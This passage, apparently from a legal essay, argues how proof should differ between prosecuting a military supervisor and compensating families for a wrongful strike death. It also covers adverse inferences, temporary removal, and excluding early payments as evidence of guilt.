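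The two proceedings also require proof of different facts. A prosecutor must show what was in the supervisor's mind. On the two-track view, the family needs to show only that the state's action killed their relative and that the death was wrongful. Even this can be hard for people in a war zone, while the state holds the flight records and the targeting log. If the state refuses to release them to a tribunal, even in private, the tribunal should be able to draw conclusions against it. The tribunal should be slower to do so against an individual supervisor, who may have no power to release the records.

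Temporary removal needs the least proof because its purpose is to protect people while the facts are uncertain. If the supervisor keeps their pay and rank, a mistaken removal is easy to correct. If the removal becomes permanent, or colleagues treat it as a disgrace, it is a penalty, and the command should have to prove fault.

Jurors at a later trial might take an early payment as an admission that the supervisor was guilty. Courts should exclude it for that purpose, as American courts generally do with repairs made after an accident. Otherwise, a state that wanted to protect its officers would have a reason to delay paying the families.
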